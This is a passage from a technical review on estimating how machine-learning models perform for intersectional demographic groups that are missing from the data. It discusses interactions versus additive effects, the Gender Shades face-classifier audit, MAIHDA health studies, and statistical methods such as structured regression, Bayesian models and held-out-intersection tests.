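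DiT did far better on pictures of simple shapes with the same pattern of missing combinations. A classifier found all three requested attributes in 97% of DiT's images of the furthest combination, compared with 1% of MaskGIT's. The test for faces is probably stricter, since two photographs can look alike for reasons unrelated to the three attributes. But the gap between 97% on shapes and 27% on faces is still a reason not to assume that results on shapes apply to people.

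Farid and colleagues also found that generators do much worse when labels are incomplete. On the shapes, DiT's score fell from 97% to 48% when they replaced the exact attribute values with text descriptions, and to 2% when the descriptions sometimes left out an attribute. Captions of real photographs often don't mention a person's age or ethnic group, so a generator trained on captions may have a similar problem.

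*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single photograph of the missing combination. The method adds different amounts of noise to copies of the photograph, then changes each copy until it reaches a nearby peak of the model's density, usually a clean image of something familiar. It selects a few of these images that together match the photograph well, represents each by a simple bell-shaped distribution, and draws new images from the product of the distributions. In an optional last step, the method trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on 256 of the new images.

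The researchers defined groups in CelebA by 14 yes/no attributes, trained on 51 combinations and held out 23. They compared the generated faces with other real photographs of the same combination. Precision is the share of generated faces that resemble the real ones, recall is the share of real faces that the generated ones cover, and the F1 score combines the two. F1 was 24.7% with the adapter and 15.6% without it. Generating images from the most similar training groups scored 1.5% at most, but making slight variations of the one photograph scored 20.2%, so most of the adapter's score could be reached without discovering any familiar parts. Recall was only 17% even with the adapter, so the generated faces missed most of the variety among real people in the group. The method needs at least one photograph of the missing group, which a developer may not have.

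### Language models as survey respondents

Social scientists have begun to use language models as simulated respondents, for example to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. They usually describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights, using one module for each demographic value.

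PARADE uses eight attributes: gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment and urban or rural residence. In the World Values Survey, these have 106 values in total. Each value gets a small set of weight changes (a LoRA module), and one more module adapts the model to the answer format. To simulate a married Catholic woman in rural Peru, PARADE adds the modules for her eight values to the original model's weights. The prompt then contains only the survey question. Training a separate module for each full profile would be impractical, because there are more than 3.4 million possible profiles and most of them would have no data.

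Cao and colleagues justify adding the modules by assuming that the attributes are independent among people who give the same answer. Bayes' rule then gives

p(answer | profile) ∝ product of p(answer | value) over the m values in the profile / p(answer)^(m − 1)

The division is needed because each factor in the product already includes the answer's overall popularity. On a log scale, each attribute value shifts an answer's score by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. For a yes/no question, this is the additive assumption in log-odds. Suppose 50% of all people, 60% of women and 70% of older people say yes. The odds are 1, 1.5 and 2.33, so the predicted odds for older women are 1.5 × 2.33 / 1 = 3.5, a probability of 78%.

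The independence assumption is false for some attributes, such as religion and country. If the members of a religion were exactly the residents of one country, the two shifts would be identical, and adding them would count the same effect twice. PARADE largely avoids this by training all eight of a respondent's modules together, which splits the effect among them, much as a regression splits an effect among its coefficients.

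Additivity is a weaker requirement than independence. For two binary attributes and a yes/no question, the log-odds add up as long as the odds ratio between the attributes is the same among people who say yes as among people who say no. If older people who say yes are disproportionately women, but older people who say no are not, there is an interaction that the formula leaves out.

The link between the formula and the modules is also approximate. Weight changes add up exactly within one layer for a given input, but later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the final answer may not add up. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the modules as reusable components rather than the separate effect of each attribute.

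They trained PARADE on the answers of 700 people and tested it on different people and different questions. One test used only people whose combination of eight values never appeared in training, although each value did. The table shows results from this test for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the three language models they used. Accuracy is the share of individual answers that the model predicted correctly. The distribution error is the average distance that the simulated answers would have to move to match the real distribution, as a share of the answer scale.

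| Method | Accuracy | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, question only | 37.8% | 0.327 |
| Person described in the prompt | 37.5% | 0.265 |
| One module trained on everyone's answers | 47.2% | 0.303 |
| CuMA, which selects among shared modules by demographics | 46.3% | 0.251 |
| PARADE | 47.6% | 0.169 |

PARADE's distribution error is about a third lower than the next best method's. It ranked first in 24 of 30 comparisons on unseen profiles, across three language models, two surveys and five measures. However, its accuracy is almost the same as that of a single module that has no information about the respondent. That module therefore gives nearly everyone the same answer to a question, so its distribution is bound to be too narrow. PARADE's answers vary more realistically across the sample, but this doesn't show that it matches answers to the correct respondents.

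The test on unseen profiles is also easier than it sounds. The 700 people in the training data had 678 different profiles, so almost any new respondent has a profile that isn't in that data. This probably explains why the distribution error was nearly the same in the main test, at 0.172. A new profile of eight values can still share seven with someone in the training data, and most of its pairs of values, such as older and female, will appear there too. By the standards of Camposampiero and colleagues, this is closer to the easier kind of test. A harder one would remove every older woman from the training data and then compare PARADE's answers with those of real older women.

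The distribution error would not reveal a failure on one intersection either, because it pools the 100 people in each test sample. Cao and colleagues pooled them because too few people shared any one profile to measure a distribution reliably. Adding modules may still work well for most people, since the answers in the US surveys mentioned earlier were close to additive. But if five of the 100 people belong to a group whose views are not additive, PARADE could be wrong about all five and its pooled error would barely change.

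## When group effects do not add up

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a US federal court ruled on a lawsuit by five Black women against the company. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The women argued that the seniority system prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) used the case to show how a court can miss discrimination by considering race and sex separately.

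The court refused to let the women sue as Black women. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, but recommended joining it to another race discrimination case against the company. The plaintiffs in that case later won in part, but it did not deal with the seniority system. The court also worried about creating new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

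The women were describing an interaction. Suppose an employer hires 40% of applicants who are white men, white women or Black men, but no Black women. The additive prediction for Black women is 40 + 40 − 40 = 40%, so the interaction contrast is −40 percentage points. The prediction is 40% on any scale, because the other three groups have the same rate. An investigator who asks separately whether the employer hires women and whether it hires Black people will find that it hires both.

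Crenshaw writes that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and ...", but she does not claim that every case of discrimination against Black women is an interaction. Sometimes they face the same treatment as white women or Black men. Sometimes they face the combined effects of one practice that disadvantages women and another that disadvantages Black people, which an additive model can describe. Sometimes they face discrimination specifically as Black women, and an additive model cannot capture this. Wolters writes in *Beyond Silos* that Sandra Fredman, in her analysis of EU law, similarly distinguishes additive discrimination, in which several kinds occur together but independently, from intersectional discrimination, in which they are inseparable.

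Intersectionality theory is also about more than statistical interactions. Much of Crenshaw's argument concerns whose experience sets the legal standard. In her account, the court in effect defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so the law protected Black women only when their experience matched that of one of these groups. Her objection would hold even if an outcome such as pay were additive.

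### How additivity breaks

An interaction can also have causes other than discrimination against a particular intersection, and the cause affects what an analyst can do about it. The hardest case is an effect that exists only for the combination. If a pension rule pays an extra £100 a week only to women over 60, the incomes of younger women and of men don't reflect it. An additive prediction for older women will be £100 a week too low, and only data on older women or knowledge of the rule can correct it.

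A threshold can create an interaction even when the group effects on the underlying score are additive. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, and that all younger men score 65, all younger women 55 and all older men 55. If the effects on the score add up, older women score 45. The approval rate is then 100% in the three known groups and zero for older women, but adding the effects on approval rates predicts 100% for older women. An analyst who can see the scores can avoid this mistake by adding the effects on the scores and then applying the threshold.

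Ceilings cause similar trouble, as in the earlier table where adding probabilities gave one missing group a rate of 110%.

Group effects may also fail to add up because the groups contain different mixtures of people. Suppose a hospital doesn't record which patients live alone, and living alone adds 30 percentage points to the readmission rate for everyone. Among patients who live with others, the rates are the same as in the earlier additive example: 10% for younger men, 14% for younger women, 20% for older men and 24% for older women. If 10% of younger men, 20% of younger women, 20% of older men and 60% of older women live alone, the overall rates are 13, 20, 26 and 42%, respectively. The additive prediction for older women is 20 + 26 − 13 = 33%, which is 9 points too low, even though age, gender and living alone have perfectly additive effects on each patient. If the hospital recorded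 who lives alone, it could estimate the effect of living alone, but it would still need to know what share of older women live alone, perhaps from a census.

Sometimes the effects do add up but the data are selective. Take the same four rates, and suppose that half of the older men who need readmission go to another hospital that doesn't share its records. The first hospital then records a readmission rate of 10% for older men instead of 20%, and predicts 14 + 10 − 10 = 14% for older women, whose true rate is 24%. The error comes from incomplete data on older men, a group the hospital does observe, so it could remain even if the analyst were right about how age and gender combine.

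Finally, the same measurement can mean different things in different groups. Body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, rises with muscle as well as fat. In *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues (2026) analysed data on about 450,000 people in England and Scotland from UK Biobank, a large medical database. The women had a slightly lower average BMI than the men, 27.1 against 27.8, but considerably more fat for their height.

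As with blood sugar in the earlier example, an additive model can adjust the effect of BMI for gender and for age, but it cannot adjust that effect further for older women. Suppose each unit of BMI raises the risk of a disease by 1 percentage point in younger men and by 2 points in everyone else. The model predicts an increase of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points per unit in older women. For an older woman 10 units above the reference BMI, the predicted risk is 10 points too high, even if the prediction at the reference BMI is correct.

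### When the missing group's inputs are somewhere else

A classifier for a group missing from the training data relies on that group's inputs falling where the other groups' data imply. For example, a test for a disease might use two blood markers, A and B, and have no women with the disease in its training data. The table gives invented marker averages for each group, in within-group standard deviations. The two markers vary independently.

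| Group | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 0 | 0 |
| Men with the disease | 4 | 0 |
| Healthy women | 0 | 2 |
| Women with the disease, as the additive assumption predicts | 4 | 2 |
| Women with the disease, in reality | 1 | 6 |

In men, the disease raises marker A and leaves marker B unchanged. The additive assumption implies that the disease does the same in women. If all four groups are equally common, the best classifier under that assumption ignores marker B and diagnoses the disease in anyone whose marker A is above 2. It correctly classifies 98% of the people in the three known groups.

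But in this example the disease mainly raises marker B in women. The classifier misses 84% of the women who have the disease, because their marker A does not exceed 2. A classifier trained with data on women with the disease could have found about 98% of them. Compositional risk minimisation, the method described earlier for classifying missing groups, would make the same mistake even with unlimited data on the three known groups. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would find almost none of the women with the disease, because it would classify women with high marker B as healthy.

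Testing on the known groups does not reveal this failure. The new patients' marker values might, since a woman with markers of 1 and 6 is more than four standard deviations from the centre of every group in the training data. A check for unusual inputs could flag her for referral to a doctor, but it could not determine whether she has the disease.

### A test on three face classifiers

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) report real error rates for a similar comparison in *Gender Shades*. In 2017 they tested three commercial systems, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 politicians from the parliaments of three African and three European countries, divided into four groups by gender and by lighter or darker skin. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the politicians but accounted for 61% to 72% of each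 system's errors.

The error rates in *Gender Shades* can be used to test the additive assumption for an auditor who has photographs of only three of the groups and wants to estimate the error rate for the fourth, darker-skinned women. They don't show what happens when a group is missing from training, because the companies did not disclose their training data, which may well have included darker-skinned women. The table applies the rule for a missing fourth cell to these error rates, all in per cent.

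| System | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Prediction for darker women, adding percentages | Prediction for darker women, adding log-odds | Actual rate for darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 | undefined | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 77.6 | 34.7 |

Adding percentages gives a prediction that is too low for all three systems, by 13 points for Microsoft, 29 for Face++ and 16 for IBM. An auditor who relied on it would have thought that Face++ misclassified darker-skinned women about as often as lighter-skinned women, when it did so almost six times as often.

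For Face++, darker skin slightly lowered the error rate for men but raised it by 28.5 points for women. Any scale that preserves the order of the rates would still show a decrease for men and an increase for women, so no such scale can make the effects additive.

For IBM, the choice of scale reverses the conclusion. If effects add on the log-odds scale, the predicted error rate for darker-skinned women is 78%, so the system did far better on them than expected. But this prediction depends on the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men, which is one mistake in about 385 photographs. A second mistake would have lowered the prediction to about 67%.

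Microsoft's system made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, and an error rate of zero has no finite log-odds. If its true error rate for them were 0.4%, adding the group effects in log-odds would predict a 22% error rate for darker-skinned women, close to the actual 20.8%. A system with a true error rate of 0.4% would get all 385 photographs of lighter-skinned men right about one time in five. So the Microsoft figures show a large interaction in percentage points but are compatible with no interaction in log-odds.

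Photograph quality could also explain the errors, because the photographs from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African politicians separately, since their photographs were more consistent. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Adding percentages would have predicted 0%, 0.5% and 4.1%, so image quality does not explain the interaction. In this subset, the log-odds prediction for IBM drops from 78% to zero, because the system made no mistakes on the 27 lighter-skinned women. Log-odds are a poor choice for an auditor when one of the known groups has hardly any errors.

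Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause. Darker skin may accompany facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the systems' training data. For example, if a system had learned to treat long hair as a sign of a woman, it would make more mistakes on women from places where short hair is common. The meaning of hair length would then depend on the group.

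Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.7% overall and 31.4% for darker-skinned women, while Kairos's rates were 6.6% and 22.5%. If the four groups made up the same shares of the data as in the original benchmark, the average error rate for the other three groups was between 2 and 3%. An additive prediction in percentage points could then have been at most 9% for darker-skinned women on either system.

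These figures no longer describe any current product, but they show that an interaction in error rates is specific to one version of a system. An auditor therefore cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to the next version.

### How large interactions are in population data

Three face classifiers are too few to show how common large interactions are. Health researchers have more systematic evidence because they routinely compare many intersectional groups using MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). In their tutorial, Evans and colleagues describe two models. The first estimates how much the groups' averages vary. The second adds one term for each attribute value and estimates how much variation between the groups is left. The variation that disappears is additive, and the rest comes from interactions.

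Hernández-Yumar, Wemrell and colleagues (2018), in *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, applied the method to 14,190 adults. They defined 108 groups by gender, age, income, education and whether the person lived alone. The variance between groups fell from 2.55 to 0.35 when they added the separate effects of these characteristics to the model, so 86% of it was additive and 14% came from interactions.

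Two of the 108 groups had no members in the survey, but the variances give an idea of how well an additive model would predict their averages. Group averages typically differed from the overall average by 1.6 BMI units (the standard deviation), but from the additive prediction by only 0.6. If the empty groups resemble the others, the additive model would predict them much better than the overall average would, though it would often be off by more than half a unit.

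Only nine groups clearly departed from the additive prediction. Average BMI was furthest above the prediction, by 1.0 unit, among women aged 36 to 64 with low income and low education who lived with others. These women also had the highest average BMI of any group. Average BMI was furthest below the prediction, by 1.2 units, among women of the same age and living situation with high income and high education. Among women of this age who lived with others, income and education therefore made more difference than the additive model predicts.

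The study may also have had a selection problem. Hernández-Yumar and colleagues excluded 31% of the adults in the original survey, mostly because they had not reported their income. If the difference in weight between people who reported their income and people who didn't was larger in some groups than in others, the exclusions could have created some interactions and hidden others.

Hutchinson and colleagues divided the people in UK Biobank into 320 groups by household income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. They used the logarithms of three measures of obesity, so effects that add in the model multiply on the original scale. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the interactions, which I converted to an approximate percentage of the measure.

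| Measure | Share of all variation that is between groups | Share of between-group variation due to interactions | Typical size of an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 6.5% | 26.5% | 2.2% |
| Fat mass index (like BMI, but counting only fat) | 25.2% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Waist-to-height ratio | 9.1% | 22.0% | 1.9% |

Fat mass has the smallest interaction share of the outcomes, but its interactions are typically the largest. The share is small because fat mass differs so much between men and women that the additive part is much larger than everything else. A high additive share therefore doesn't guarantee a small error for a missing group. The size of the interactions, in the outcome's units, is a better guide to that error.

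Interactions tended to raise BMI among Black women with low incomes in deprived neighbourhoods and to lower it among affluent white women. Among men, the pattern was roughly the opposite. For people under 55 with the highest incomes in the least deprived neighbourhoods, the additive model predicts a gap of about 1.5 BMI units between Black and white people of either sex, but the estimated gap was 2.2 units among women and 0.4 among men. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that BMI rose with income among Black men in deprived neighbourhoods, whereas it generally fell with income.

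Both studies support additivity as a first approximation. It accounts for at least 73% of the differences between groups on every measure reported here, and for BMI in the UK data it roughly halves the typical error compared with predicting the overall average. But an additive model would underestimate the BMI of poor middle-aged women in Spain and of poor Black women in the UK, whose average BMI is the highest. A health service that relied on it would give too low a priority to the groups with the greatest need.

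### What a high additive share can hide

Evans and colleagues warn that the additive share summarises all the groups together, so it can be high even when the model predicts one group badly. Suppose that 105 of the 106 Spanish groups with data followed the additive model exactly, and the remaining group had an average BMI 3 units above its prediction (about 8 kg for someone 1.65 metres tall). The additive share would still be about 97% of the variation between groups. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend looking at each group's interaction as well as the overall share.

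Looking at each group is less informative when some groups are small, because MAIHDA pulls the estimates for small groups towards the additive prediction. This shrinkage protects against mistaking chance for an interaction. In the simplest version, the method multiplies a group's observed departure by

R = V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance of the interactions, W is the variance between individuals in the same group, and n is the number of people in the group. In the Spanish study V is 0.35 and W is 18.09. If a group's observed average is 2 BMI units above the additive prediction, the method reports a departure of about 1.8 units for a group of 500 people, 0.7 for a group of 30 and 0.3 for a group of 10. Thirty-one of the Spanish groups had fewer than 30 members.

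The groups most affected by this are often minorities within minorities. Even in UK Biobank, three of the 320 groups had fewer than ten people, all of them Black men in the least deprived neighbourhoods. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate interactions for such men. To avoid more groups this small, they merged people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese origin into one Asian category, which may conceal differences among them.

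Discrimination claims have also failed in court because the numbers were small. Crenshaw describes Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, in which a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court did not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could not use the company's overall statistics for either group. The court then counted only the Black women it considered qualified. It calculated that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have brought their share to the expected level, and it did not accept so small a shortfall as evidence of discrimination.

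## Estimating how well a model works for a missing group

An auditor can extrapolate a model's error rate to a missing group in the same way as any other outcome. The earlier check on three face classifiers used the simplest method, adding and subtracting the error rates of three groups. More attributes create more groups, many of them small, so the auditor also has to decide how much to rely on each group's own figures and how much on those of related groups.

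### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues developed structured regression for groups with some evaluation data but not much. In their samples of 5,000 diabetes patients, race, age band and gender define 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups have fewer than 25 patients, and eight have fewer than 10, including the group of Hispanic women over 80, which has six.

The method first measures the error rate in each group separately, then fits a linear regression to the 32 measurements:

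estimate = baseline + attribute terms + a term for that group alone + terms for its other features

There are ten attribute terms (four races, four age bands and two genders) and 32 group terms. The other features are averages over the group's records, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year.

With one term per group, the regression could reproduce every measurement exactly, including the noise. To prevent this, it minimises

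sum over groups of (estimate − measured rate)² / variance of the measured rate + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all terms except the baseline)

The first part gives more weight to larger groups, whose rates are more precise. The second part, a lasso penalty, sets many of the terms to exactly zero. The estimates equal the measured rates when λ is zero and are the same for every group when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and testing it on the rest. One term for "over 80" can account for high error rates in eight groups at once, so it adds less to the penalty than eight separate terms would. A group gets its own term only if its data depart far enough from the additive pattern.

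The weights require a variance for each group, which is hard to estimate from six patients. If the model is right about all six, for example, the estimated variance of their error rate is zero. The method therefore assumes that each group's variance is a shared constant divided by the number of patients in the group.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method by training a readmission model on a quarter of the data, using the other 73,988 admissions as the ground truth, and drawing 20 evaluation samples from them. Structured regression was much more accurate than the separate group rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

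Two simpler methods, which pull every group's estimate towards the overall average and ignore the group's attributes, did about as well. So most of the gain in this test probably came from this shrinkage, not from the attribute terms. Shrinkage can't help a group that has no measured rate. The attribute terms did matter when Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) tested a related method, *SureMap*, on US census data. Adding single-attribute effects improved the estimates substantially, while adding pairwise interactions made them slightly worse.

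### Testing whether harms add up

Herlihy and colleagues also test whether the harm to an intersectional group is additive. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 15% of words wrong for white women, 20% for white men and 30% for Black women (invented figures). The additive prediction for Black men is 35%. An error rate of 32% would make the harm sub-additive, and 42% would make it super-additive. To test this, they fit one regression with attribute terms only and another that also has interaction terms, then check whether the second fits the data better than chance would explain.

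They applied the test to five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and a recogniser that makes many errors on one recording of a person will probably make many on the others. When they averaged the errors for each speaker first, they found clear effects of race and gender but no evidence of an interaction. They note that an interaction could still exist. With about 26 speakers per group on average, the test could easily fail to detect a moderate one.

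The test can also give false alarms. Herlihy and colleagues ran it on four simulated data sets, only one of which had an interaction between age and race. The test detected that interaction and correctly found none in two of the others. In the fourth, it indicated an interaction even though the outcome depended only on how many diagnoses the patients had.

### When the group has no data

Suppose the six Hispanic women over 80 are missing from the evaluation data. Data on the other 31 groups cannot determine their group term, so the penalty sets it to zero. The estimate for these women is then the baseline plus the terms for "Hispanic", "woman" and "over 80", which is the additive prediction. The penalty also shrinks the attribute terms, so the estimate will usually be closer to the overall average than that of an ordinary additive model. If the model works much worse than average for these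 women, this shrinkage makes the estimate too optimistic.

The group's averages for other features are also unavailable, unless the auditor can get them elsewhere. For example, a hospital might have records of older Hispanic women without knowing which of them were readmitted. It could calculate their average number of earlier stays, but not their readmission rate.

Earlier models' results can help estimate a new model's accuracy. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions per type. Pulling the estimates towards a common average barely helped. When they also used records of how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, the typical error of their best method was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.2 from estimating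 each type separately. They suggest extending the approach to types of task with no graded answers. For a missing demographic group, the equivalent records would be earlier models' error rates on that group.

Estimates can also draw on results from other users of the same model. Khodak and colleagues combine summary figures from several customers of one developer. They tested this on an income classifier trained on Californian data, treating the other US states and Puerto Rico as the customers. Using the other customers' results typically halved the error of rates calculated separately for each group, and it helped in all but two places. A customer with no data on older women could borrow results from one that has some. This would replace the additive assumption with the assumption that the model works about as well for older women in both places.

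An auditor should also check which rule produced the estimate. Khodak and colleagues' simplest baseline gives a group with no data the overall error rate, so the estimate leaves out even the known effects of age and gender.

### A realistic margin of error

*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, switches to a different interval formula for one common measure of accuracy when a group has 50 members or fewer. But no formula based on a group's own records can give an interval for a group with no records. Structured regression can give one, but it leaves out the possibility that the group departs from the additive prediction, because the interval comes from refitting the regression to resampled data and the missing group's own term is zero in every refit.

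The multilevel model that Evans and colleagues describe, which the previous section used for body mass index, includes this possibility:

group's true rate = additive prediction + departure

It treats the departures as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, which it estimates from the groups with data. As a group's sample shrinks to nothing, the best guess for its departure goes to zero, but the uncertainty about the departure rises to the full τ. The missing group's departure has no influence on the data, so it is independent of the error in the additive prediction, and the two variances add up:

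standard error for the missing group = √(s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the additive prediction. If s is 2 percentage points and τ is 3, the combined standard error is √13, or 3.6 points, and the 95% range is about ±7 points. For an additive prediction of 15%, the range is 8 to 22%, compared with 11 to 19% if τ is left out.

These values are realistic for an auditor with about 400 patients in each of 31 groups and none in the 32nd. Even unlimited data on the 31 groups would only narrow the range from ±7.1 to ±6.8 points, because the missing group's departure would still be unknown and the other groups' departures would still affect the additive fit.

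The value of τ is uncertain. If data from 31 groups gave an estimate of 3 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 4.6, which corresponds to ranges of ±5 to ±10.5 points. With two binary attributes and one missing group, the auditor can't estimate τ from the data, because an additive model fits the three known rates exactly and leaves no departures to measure. They would have to take τ from another source, such as an audit of a similar system.

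The calculation also assumes that the missing group departs from additivity about as far as the other groups do. In the *Gender Shades* audit, Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women was 29 percentage points above the additive prediction, almost ten times a τ of 3. A group may also be missing for a reason that affects the model's errors, such as when its members stopped using a service that worked badly for them.

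The additive assumption is especially doubtful if the group is missing from the training data as well as the evaluation data. The model was then trained on every group whose error rate the auditor can measure, but not on the missing one. For example, a hair-colour classifier trained without blond women classified only 4% of them correctly, and an auditor could not have foreseen this by finding only small departures from additivity among the other groups.

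### Bayesian models of sparse groups

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a classifier predicts that someone will reoffend. Its hierarchical logistic regression assumes that a group's log-odds are normally distributed around an additive prediction, and estimates the spread from the data. For an empty group, the range is lopsided in percentage points. If the additive prediction is 20% and the spread is 0.3 in log-odds, the 95% range is 12 to 31%, ignoring any error in the additive prediction.

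Foulds and colleagues tested ways of estimating disparity on US census data, with groups defined by gender, race and nationality. They measured disparity as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. With 1% of the data, estimates based on raw counts missed the full-data value by an average of 2.1, a factor of eight in the ratio. Hierarchical logistic regression missed it by 0.34, a factor of 1.4. On data about reoffending, a purely additive logistic regression did better than the hierarchical one.

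The published version of the paper includes a harder test, in which Foulds and colleagues kept all 40 nationality categories separate. The average distance between the estimated rates of high income and those in the test data was 0.24 for raw counts and 0.12 for hierarchical logistic regression. But a Bayesian version of the additive model and a method that adds equal numbers of imaginary cases to every group also scored 0.12. When most groups are tiny, there is too little data to estimate how they depart from the additive pattern, so a model that allows for departures has little advantage in accuracy, and its main benefit for an empty group is a more realistic range of uncertainty.

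Adding imaginary cases, which gave the empty group a rate of 50% in the earlier readmission example, is risky for a different reason. Molina and Loiseau (2022) point out in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that if other groups have rates on both sides of 50%, the empty group has no effect on the largest measured disparity. An audit could therefore miss the worst-treated group.

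### Bounds from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau try to derive the disparity between intersectional groups from statistics on single attributes, which are much easier to estimate. The result is exact if the attributes are independent, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same prediction. In that case, the ratios for the separate attributes multiply. If a lender approves men 1.25 times as often as women and younger people 1.6 times as often as older people, it approves younger men twice as often as older women. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so this is the additive assumption applied to log probabilities.

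Real attributes are rarely independent, so Molina and Loiseau derive an upper bound that allows for some dependence. The logarithm of the ratio is at most

(sum of the largest single-attribute log ratios) + 2√2 × s* / √δ

where s* measures how far the attributes are from independence. The bound may fail for a share δ of comparisons between randomly chosen people. With s* at 0.1 and δ at 10%, the second term multiplies the ratio by 2.4, so the lender's ratio of 2 becomes a bound of 4.9.

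In tests on US census data with eight attributes, the simple sum was reasonably close to the true disparity, but the bounds were loose. Molina and Loiseau call the bounds "not very effective" and consider them mainly useful for explaining how the two kinds of disparity relate. The bounds also allow exceptions, which is a problem for a missing group. A group that makes up 1% of the population takes part in only about 2% of comparisons, so all the comparisons involving it could be among the 10% that the bound doesn't cover.

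Single-attribute statistics are more useful when they come from a source that includes the missing group. Suppose a national report finds that a system makes errors on 8% of all women, a quarter of whom are older. The error rate for older women can't be above 8 / 0.25 = 32%, because at that rate they would account for every error on women. If the auditor also knows that the rate for younger women is 6%, the rate for older women must be (8 − 0.75 × 6) / 0.25 = 14%. This calculation doesn't assume additivity, but it magnifies mistakes in the reported figures. If the true rate for all women is 9% instead of 8%, the rate for older women is 18% instead of 14%.

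### How large an interaction would change the decision

The auditor may need only enough information to decide whether to use the model, not a precise error rate. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor calculates how far the missing group's error rate would have to differ from the additive prediction to change that decision.

Suppose a hospital will use a model only for groups with an error rate of 20% or less, and the additive prediction for older women is 15%. A departure of more than +5 percentage points would reverse the decision. The auditor can compare this figure with the departures in other groups. If τ is 3 points, one or two groups out of 31 would typically have a departure that large. When the multilevel model also accounts for the 2-point standard error of the additive prediction, it gives about an 8% chance that the true error rate for older women exceeds 20%. The hospital might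 accept that risk for a reminder system but not for a system that decides who receives treatment.

If the limit were 30%, the decision would be wrong only if the departure were at least +15 points, or five times τ, which would make older women very unlike the other groups. The analysis can't rule this out, but it lets doctors see what they would have to believe to reject the model. They may know of a reason to believe it, such as a symptom that has a different meaning in older women.

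The size of departure that would reverse the decision doesn't depend on τ, so an auditor can report it even when there are too few groups to estimate τ. Reporting it also makes the choice of scale easier to assess. If adding effects in log-odds moves the prediction from 15% to 17%, the choice of scale alone accounts for two of the five points needed to reverse the decision.

### The held-out-intersection test

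An auditor can check the method by treating a group that has data as if it were missing. In the simplest version, the auditor removes the group from the evaluation data, predicts its error rate from the other groups, and compares the prediction with the measured rate. The auditor repeats this for every group whose error rate can be predicted from the others.

If the real missing group was also absent from training, the auditor should remove the chosen group from the training data and retrain the model before testing it, as Mahajan and colleagues did in their experiments on compositional risk minimisation. The auditor can then measure how the model performs on a group absent from its training data, and estimate τ from how far the results depart from the additive prediction. This requires access to the training data and retraining the model once for each chosen group, which an outside auditor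 may not be able to do.

The comparison has to allow for noise in the measured rate. If a held-out group has 25 people and an error rate of 15%, the standard error of its measured rate is 7 points, so a 10-point difference from the prediction could easily be chance. Kawano and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation overstated the error of the chosen method several times over, because the held-out measurements were themselves noisy. They correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise. As a rough example, if predictions for groups like this one miss by a root mean square of 8 points, the average squared miss is 64, of which noise accounts for 51. The remaining 13 corresponds to a prediction error of 3.6 points.

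The test can show that the method is not reliable across the whole table. If the 95% ranges account for measurement noise, they should miss one or two of the 31 groups' measured rates. If they miss eight, the ranges are too narrow or the additive model is wrong. Predictions that are mostly too high or mostly too low for people who belong to several minorities would also be a warning, even if each error is small.

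Passing held-out tests on populated groups supports the prediction for an empty group only to the extent that the empty group resembles the ones tested. If older Hispanic women were the empty group and the model's error rate for them were 60% instead of 15%, every test on the other 31 groups would give the same result.

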